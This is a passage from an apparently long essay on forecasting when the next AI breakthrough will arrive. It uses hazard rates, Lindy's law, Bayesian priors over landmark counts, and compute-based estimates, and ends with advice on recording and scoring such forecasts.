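$N(w)$ is the set of concepts linked to $w$. If two concepts share three neighbours with 10, 100 and 1,000 links, the score is 0.43 + 0.22 + 0.14, or about 0.8. Another useful input is the product of the two concepts' link counts, which predicts that popular concepts are more likely to be joined.

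The program predicts very well which pairs will become linked. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing at random gives 0.5. Maillart and colleagues got between 0.954 and 0.967 when they repeated the work on robotics, advanced materials and brain implants, compared with about 0.90 for earlier programs. The predicted number of papers was typically off by 57% after one year and 82% after five.

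Maillart and colleagues say they forecast links between concepts, not breakthroughs in the sense of results with a large impact. They regard links as necessary for a breakthrough, but only a few links lead to one. Suppose a field has 1,000 concepts, and so 499,500 pairs, of which 1% will become linked. A program with an AUC of 0.96 might catch 89% of those pairs and wrongly flag 11% of the others. It would flag about 59,000 pairs, of which only one in 13 would become linked. If one new link in 1,000 mattered greatly, the flagged pairs would include four or five such links.

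The inputs also favour the wrong pairs of concepts. Two popular concepts with many shared neighbours are likely to be combined soon, but the combination will surprise few people. The maser combined stimulated emission with resonant cavities, ideas from two groups that had little else in common, so a score that counts shared neighbours would probably have ranked that pair very low.

A program that predicts new links between topics would have failed for a simpler reason on reinforcement learning on chains of thought, because that link was already in the literature two years before o1. Papers had combined language models with reinforcement learning by 2020, in work on human feedback, and *STaR* combined both with written reasoning in 2022.

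## Modelling when the next breakthrough will arrive

A forecaster who cannot say which method will come next can still estimate when one will come. The delays described so far all had the same parts, so a model of timing can add those parts up:

$$\text{arrival}=\text{possible date}+\text{search time}+\text{development time}$$

### From a rate to a date

The search needs a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Before the possible date the hazard rate is zero, because no amount of effort can produce a working version. After it, somebody may succeed at any moment. If $h(u)$ is the rate $u$ years after the possible date, the chance that somebody finds the method within $s$ years is

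$$P(\text{search}\le s)=1-\exp\left(-\int_0^s h(u)\,du\right)$$

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate $h$ per year, the probability that the next one arrives within $s$ years is $1-e^{-hs}$, and the median wait is $\ln 2/h$. A rate of 0.08 a year gives a median wait of 8.7 years.

The rate should rise as more people search. Suppose research effort grows 50% a year and the rate grows in proportion, so that $h(u)=0.08\times1.5^u$. Setting the chance to one half and solving for $s$ gives

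$$s=\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\ln 2}{0.08}\right),\qquad g=\ln 1.5\approx0.405$$

which is about 3.7 years. That is probably too short, because twice as many researchers do not search twice as fast. Some of them grab the same apple, as in Price's picture of blindfolded men reaching into a tree. If the rate grows only with the square root of effort, or about 22% a year, the median is 5.0 years.

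| Search rate | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.08 | 8% | 21% | 33% | 55% | 8.7 years |
| Grows 22% a year | 8% | 28% | 50% | 93% | 5.0 years |
| Grows 50% a year | 9% | 37% | 73% | over 99% | 3.7 years |

The growth rate has little effect on next year's forecast but a very large effect on the next decade's. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a decent argument for the top row in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts that researchers find the easy ideas first, but says that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually keep the time between advances roughly constant. He thinks AI will advance faster than that because its workforce has grown so fast and AI systems are joining it. By Anthropic's own count, which Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI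 research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading work is not the same as finding new methods, so a forecaster can't use this figure to choose among the lower rows.

The other two terms add to these figures. If a method will not be possible for another two years, the median rises from 8.7 years to 10.7. If development then takes ten months, which seems to be the most that o1 needed, the median for reliable use is about 11.5 years. Alexander expects development to take less time in future. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they would already have when the next method appeared.

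### Where 8% a year comes from

The rate of 0.08 is close to a figure that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario *AI 2027*, gave in an online discussion in 2025. He thought people should allow for new breakthroughs, such as online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, and "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. His estimate was "Maybe like 8%/yr?"

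Kokotajlo offered no calculation or list of past cases, so the figure is an informed guess. It covers only breakthroughs that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once companies had scaled them up and tinkered with them, so the rate for breakthroughs of any kind should be higher. Another participant in the discussion suspected that this number was the real source of their disagreement, because several architectures, such as diffusion models that write text, already existed but had not yet been tried at scale.

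An 8% chance each year gives a hazard rate of 0.083 and a median wait of 8.3 years. Adding the year or two of scaling gives a median of about ten years for superhuman coders by this route alone. But they could also arrive through steady improvement of existing methods. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses the pace of ordinary progress to estimate how long it would take to automate AI research, and notes that "a single large breakthrough" could make it faster.

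A forecaster can combine the chances of ordinary progress and of a breakthrough. Suppose ordinary progress gives a 30% chance of superhuman coders within three years. A breakthrough has to come in the first year and a half to leave time for scaling, and at Kokotajlo's rate of 8% a year the chance of that is about 12%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.70\times0.88$, or about 38%. Including breakthroughs therefore adds about eight points to a three-year forecast, and many more to a ten-year one.

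### Counting from the last landmark

Alexander wanted a forecast that didn't require guessing the rate. He was answering people who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable and flexible as a person, must be far away because language models can never become AGI without a "new paradigm". He asked how long a new paradigm usually takes, and used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has.

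In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander explains the law with geysers. A walker who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would be astonished to see it erupt within the hour. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. The reasoning is that the walker has turned up at a random point in the gap between two eruptions. If $t$ is the time since the last eruption and $W$ the time until the next, then $t/(t+W)$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than $s$ whenever that fraction is smaller than $t/(t+s)$, so

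$$P(W>s)=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of another breakthrough of that size within nine more years. It gives a 25% chance within three years, since the chance of no such breakthrough in that time is 9/(9+3), or 75%. Counting from 2010, Alexander's date for the start of modern deep learning, gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander concluded that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as either of these should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

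But Alexander's own list of landmarks ends with chain of thought and test-time compute in 2024. Counting from 2024 gives a median of two years and a 25% chance within eight months. Both calculations are correct. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus object to language models as such, so 2017 is a sensible starting point for forecasting the breakthrough they think is missing. To forecast the next method on the scale of o1, it makes more sense to count from 2024.

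The rule gives implausible answers right after a breakthrough. A week after o1-preview, it would have given a 50% chance of another such breakthrough within the next week.

### Why the rule holds, and when it fails

The formula implies a hazard rate that falls as the wait goes on. After $t$ years without a breakthrough it is $1/t$, or 11% a year at nine years. Ord showed in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that this estimate can fall even if the true rate is constant, provided nobody knows what the true rate is. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate was low all along. The effect therefore doesn't require things to become sturdier with age or ideas to become harder to find, as people often assume.

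Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derived the same formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They were modifying Laplace's rule, which gives an event that has happened $S$ times in $T$ trials a probability of $(S+1)/(T+2)$ on the next trial. If a region has gone ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade when a decade is one trial, but 11/21, or 52%, when each year is a trial. The length of a trial is arbitrary, so it should not affect the answer. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2, which is also what Lindy's law gives.

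Sevilla and Erdil's version treats the rate $\lambda$ as unknown and gives every order of magnitude equal weight beforehand. They then add one imaginary success, to stop the rate from being vanishingly small, and update on $t$ years without an event. Averaging the chance of $s$ more silent years over the rates that remain plausible gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\;t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

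They warn that the imaginary success makes the rule predict the next breakthrough too soon when little time has passed and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. The forecast made a week after o1-preview fails for this reason.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule more broadly, in the form that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made famous. It objects that people usually know something about the relevant time scale, which a rule based only on present age ignores. For example, the rule gives a one-year-old baby even odds of dying within a year and a 90-year-old even odds of reaching 180. Alexander largely agrees, since he recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance". AI forecasters know roughly when stronger base models and more chips will arrive, so they are not that ignorant.

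The rule's past record doesn't help us judge it. In 2012, two years after Alexander's date for deep learning, it would have predicted two more years until the next landmark, but the wait was five. In 2015 it would have predicted five, but the wait was two. In any completed gap, whatever its length, the median forecast is too short during the first half and too long during the second, so being too short half the time is not evidence that the rule works.

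### Counting every landmark

Lindy's law uses only one date, but Alexander's list has several. After 2010, the list includes the transformer in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024, which makes three landmarks in 16 years. The 2010 landmark does not count because the period starts with it and so was certain to include it.

Suppose landmarks arrive at random at an unknown steady rate. A common neutral starting point is the Jeffreys prior, which gives a rate $\lambda$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Updating it on three events in 16 years gives a gamma distribution with shape 3.5 and an average rate of 3.5/16, or 0.22 a year. The chance of no landmark in the next $s$ years is then

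$$P(W>s)=\left(\frac{16}{16+s}\right)^{3.5}$$

The chance of no landmark in three years is 55%, so the chance of at least one is about 45%. The exponent depends on the prior. Sevilla and Erdil's prior gives an exponent of 3 without the imaginary success, which makes the three-year chance 40%, and an exponent of 4 with it, which makes the chance 50%. This ten-point difference is a fair measure of how uncertain the estimate is with only three events as data.

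| Method | What it forecasts | Chance within 3 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 8% a year | A breakthrough that leads to superhuman coders | 22% | 8.3 years |
| Lindy's law from 2010 | Something as big as deep learning | 16% | 16 years |
| Lindy's law from 2017 | Something as big as the transformer | 25% | 9 years |
| Lindy's law from 2024 | Something as big as reasoning models | 60% | 2 years |
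| Three landmarks in 16 years | Any landmark of the kind on Alexander's list | 45% | 3.5 years |

Most of the disagreement in the table comes from the second column. Kokotajlo's rate is a little over a third of the landmark rate, so the two rates are consistent if about one landmark in three would be enough to produce superhuman coders. That share is not absurd, and it seems high to me only if the landmarks include minor ones.

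A more elaborate model would probably not do better. *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* discusses the Makridakis competitions, which compared forecasting methods on real data and found that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. Well-chosen complex methods can outperform simple ones, but they need plenty of data, and AI has only a handful of landmarks.

Three or four cases are too few to show whether breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, since even 144 mathematical conjectures were not enough to show this for proofs. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected these conjectures, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. A constant rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted them reasonably well, but so did three other families of curves, and there was too little data to distinguish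 between them. The number of mathematicians had been growing all along, which hid the underlying pattern, and the list probably missed many conjectures that were proved quickly.

Hisano and Sornette also gave a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024, which nobody did. A rate of 0.01 a year gives the same figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed by 2012, when they made the forecast. For the remaining 12, the same rate gives 11%, or 13% if the rate grows 2% a year with the number of mathematicians. A forecaster has to calculate the chance from today, given that the event has not happened yet.

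Their inclusion of the open conjectures is worth copying. In the earlier example, 100 methods became possible over ten years, and inventors had found 37 of them after an average wait of 2.8 years. Dividing 37 by the 104 years those methods waited in total gives a rate of 0.36 a year, far above the true 0.10. The 63 undiscovered methods had waited another 264 years between them, and adding those years to the total gives 37 divided by 368, or 0.10. This correction removes most of the bias, but it requires a list of ideas that have not worked yet, and nobody keeps one for AI.

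### Several missing insights

AGI, or any other distant goal, may need more than one new idea. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who reports that AI insiders believe AGI needs several, and that they expect these discoveries because past ones have come at a good rate.

Suppose three insights are missing and researchers find each at a rate of 0.2 a year. If they can search for all three at once without slowing any search down, they will have all three when the slowest search succeeds. If they can find each insight only after the one before it, the total wait is the sum of the three waits.

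| Missing insights | Chance of having them all within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 3.5 years |
| Three, searched for at the same time | 65% | 7.9 years |
| Three, each needing the one before | 32% | 13.4 years |

Insiders can be right about the rate of breakthroughs and still wait a long time. At 0.2 a year, the median wait for three in sequence is 13.4 years. The rate may also be lower than it looks, because some past landmarks would not be needed for a particular goal. If only half of them count, the median wait is almost 27 years. But if the rate starts at 0.2 and grows 50% a year, the median wait falls to 4.6 years. Disagreement about how fast research is accelerating can easily matter more than disagreement about how many ideas are missing.

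### What a long silence implies

When nobody has found a method, a forecaster can ask whether it was ever possible. Suppose there are even odds that an idea is already possible, and that researchers would find a possible one at a rate of 0.5 a year. The chance of four silent years is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, if the idea is possible, and 100% if it is not. The odds that it is possible fall to

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-2}}{0.5\,e^{-2}+0.5}\approx12\%$$

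Part of the silence may be publication delay, though. If a laboratory could have withheld a result for ten months, outsiders can count only three years and two months without a breakthrough, and the answer is 17%.

The rate matters much more than that correction. At 0.1 a year, four years without a discovery lower the chance that the idea is possible only to 40%. Nobody knows the rate for an unknown idea, so it is better to consider an easy version and a hard one. Say there is a 50% chance that the idea is not possible, a 25% chance that it is possible with a rate of 0.5 a year, and a 25% chance that it is possible with a rate of 0.05. After four years without a discovery, the chance that it is possible is still 32%, and most of that belongs to the hard version. The chance of a discovery in the following year has dropped from 11% to about 3%. People who want to drop a neglected idea can point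 to the 3%, but the 32% chance that it is possible is a reason to keep it on a list.

Tom Davidson built a forecast of AGI on this sort of updating. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) needs four inputs: the chance of success in the first trial, the strength of that starting belief, the definition of a trial, and a "regime start-time", after which failures count as evidence. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the basic version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. With a first-trial chance $f$ and the weakest standard starting belief, the chance after $n$ failures is

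$$\frac{1}{1/f+n}$$

If $f$ is 20%, four failures reduce the chance for the next year to 11%, and two failures reduce it to 14%.

The regime start-time serves the same purpose as the possible date. A single start-time makes sense for AGI as a whole, which Davidson was forecasting, but a forecast for a particular method needs a new one whenever a precondition changes. DeepSeek's failures to teach its 7- and 16-billion-parameter models to reason were good evidence about models of that size, but poor evidence about the larger V3-Base. A forecaster who counted those failures against the method itself would have become more pessimistic just before it worked.

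### Lists made in hindsight

Every estimate based on landmarks depends on the judgement of whoever drew up the list. Alexander's list traces the development of language models, so it leaves out diffusion models and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Anyone writing a list that year would have put AlphaGo near the top. Adding GPT-3 and diffusion models makes five landmarks in 16 years and raises the chance of another within three years from 45% to 61%. Dropping human feedback from the original list instead, on the grounds that chatbots were a product and not a discovery, lowers the chance to 35%.

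Recent years are the hardest to judge. A method from 2025 or 2026 may turn out to matter as much as o1 but be missing from every current list, which makes the estimated rate of breakthroughs too low. Forecasters can't fix this for past landmarks, but for future ones they can write down in advance what will count, such as a compute-equivalent gain of at least ten on several unrelated kinds of task.

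A deeper objection is that breakthroughs may not be separate events. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* includes Ethan Mollick's comparison with computer chips, whose density grew exponentially for 60 years because engineers moved to a new approach whenever an old one reached its limits. A plot of density would show a smooth line. If AI is similar, counting breakthroughs adds nothing to a forecast that extends the trend. It may even mislead, because an observer can lower the standard for a breakthrough without noticing and see them arriving ever faster while each contributes less.

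The two approaches overlap. Epoch AI put the gain from reasoning training at about tenfold, and if landmarks of that size arrive at 0.22 a year, they multiply effective computing power by $10^{0.22}$, or about 1.7, in an average year. A trend fitted to the past already includes that contribution. According to the same post, projections of progress already allow for new methods, so adding an average breakthrough on top counts it twice. The 30% in the example with superhuman coders has to come from a trend that excludes large breakthroughs, and few published trends do. Still, reasoning models steepened the trend, so a forecast that only extended the older one would have been too low.

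Alexander expects companies to ignore new paradigms as long as bigger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which growth will resume. A forecasting model would then need a search rate that is low while bigger models keep improving and jumps when progress slows. A long wait for a new paradigm during the low-search period would be little evidence of how hard the ideas are. OpenAI's history is evidence against the strong form of this prediction, because Brown and Sutskever were already discussing reasoning while scaling still worked.

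### Whether exact timing is knowable

Gwern's *Timing Technology* argues that people can often foresee what will happen but almost never when. Its main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book on the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described much of what became ordinary in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of them got rich, because they were a few years early or late. One analyst expected smartphones to take off in the middle of 2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly did. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, half a century before the screens and computers were good enough.

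Virtual reality also shows search time, the delay between an invention becoming possible and someone building it. Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, has said that somebody could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in 2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. Luckey sold the company to Facebook in 2014 for more than $2 billion, and his account may be as prone to hindsight as anyone else's.

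The arithmetic supports Gwern. Even a forecaster who knew that the rate was exactly 0.08 per year could say only that the search has an 80% chance of taking between 1.3 and 29 years. More research into the rate would not narrow that range, because it comes from chance in the search itself. A better estimate of the rate makes the probabilities for each year more accurate, but it cannot give the date of the breakthrough.

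How much an error in timing matters depends on what the forecast is for. Most of Gwern's cases are startups, whose founders have to bet everything on one moment, so an error of three years can be fatal. A government or a laboratory can prepare for several dates at once, so it can use a forecast of a 45% chance within three years. Gwern advises keeping many small bets going and returning to old failures when conditions have changed. For AI research, that means rerunning failed methods whenever a much stronger base model appears, which costs little compared with training the model.

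### Starting from the task

All the methods so far extrapolate from past landmarks or from periods without them. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks this works for tasks that AI already does moderately well and fails for tasks it cannot do at all. He gives the example of a table Andrew Ng published in 2016 of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people cared about nine years later. Economists who extrapolated from the AI of their day made similar mistakes in 2013 and after 2016.

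Erdil instead asks what a task requires and compares that with the resources available. The human brain runs human-level intelligence on about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and about $10^{24}$ operations, roughly 30 years of its activity, are enough to train it. Leading AI systems passed that training figure around 2023. A lifetime of human experience is also enough data, and companies can match that for most tasks. By elimination, the missing piece is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

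Evolution found that algorithm using much less than $10^{45}$ operations, a ceiling Erdil takes from the physical limits on useful computation. He puts the total that people have spent so far somewhere between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$. Knowing nothing else, he spreads the chance of success evenly over the powers of ten in between. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the remaining powers of ten, so the chance of success is

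$$\frac{\log_{10}1000}{45-30}=\frac{3}{15}=20\%$$

Starting from $10^{26}$ gives 3/19, or 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, or about 2% a year. He thinks this is too low because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more training and can run many copies of a trained model.

This method usefully ties the hazard rate to computing power instead of the calendar, so the rate rises automatically when companies build faster. Its weakness is that it spreads probability evenly, and the only reason to do so is that we don't know a better distribution. The answer is also sensitive to the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from $10^{45}$ to $10^{40}$ changes the answer to 30%. The method also treats discovery as a blind search by computers, whereas o1 came from people who already had several good ideas and tried them.

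Erdil's reasoning is more useful for estimating when the preconditions for a breakthrough will be met than for forecasting how the search for it will go. One such precondition, a base model's success rate on a set of problems, depends on how hard the problems are and on the resources that went into the model.

### Making a forecast

A usable forecast starts with a definition of "breakthrough" that a stranger could apply. For example, it could be a new training method that improves performance on at least three unrelated kinds of task as much as using ten times the compute would, in a product the public can use.

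The forecaster next lists candidate ideas, what each one needs, and when each missing precondition is expected, preferably as a range of dates. Suppose there are ten ideas, including a few placeholders for ones that nobody has proposed. Five need nothing new, two need a stronger base model, expected in a year, and three need much cheaper computing, expected in three years.

The rate is for a whole class of ideas rather than any one of them. If each of 20 ideas has a rate of 0.004 a year, the median wait for a particular one is 173 years, but the median wait for the first of them is 8.7 years. Judging how often ideas of a certain sort work is hard, but it is easier than judging whether one idea will work, which is close to hopeless, as the forecasts of 2022 showed. The forecaster starts from a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a starting probability. Here the forecaster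 could use the landmark rate of 0.22 a year or the record of inventions since 1900 on Potter's list.

Suppose the forecaster settles on 0.15 a year for the five ideas that are possible now, and assumes the other five are equally promising. The rate rises to 0.21 after one year and 0.30 after three. Allowing a year for development, a product within three years requires a discovery in the first two, and a product within five years requires one in the first four:

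$$1-e^{-(0.15+0.21)}\approx30\%,\qquad 1-e^{-(0.15+2\times0.21+0.30)}\approx58\%$$

Someone who treated all ten ideas as possible today and ignored development would have got 59% and 78%. Uncertainty about when the preconditions will be met would widen the forecast, and growing effort would raise it.

The forecaster records the numbers with the date, the definition of the breakthrough and the reasons, and revises them when something changes. The estimated rate rises if a precondition is met early and falls slightly if a year passes without the breakthrough, after allowing for publication delay. Without a written record, hindsight bias will make the forecast seem more accurate than it was.

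We score these forecasts in bits of surprise, as we did the Olympiad forecasts, and lower scores are better. If no such product exists after three years, the 30% forecast scores 0.5 bits and the 59% forecast 1.3. If one does exist, they score 1.7 and 0.8. A single result is very weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Over 20 independent questions, though, forecasts of 30% should come true about six times and forecasts of 59% about twelve, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce.

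Breakthroughs are too rare to supply 20 questions, so most of the questions have to be about parts of the forecast. A forecaster can predict when a base model will first solve 5% of some set of problems in one attempt, whether a published small-scale result will still hold in a model ten times larger, or how many months a rival will need to copy a new method. These questions resolve within a year or two and test the preconditions, the search rate and the development time separately.
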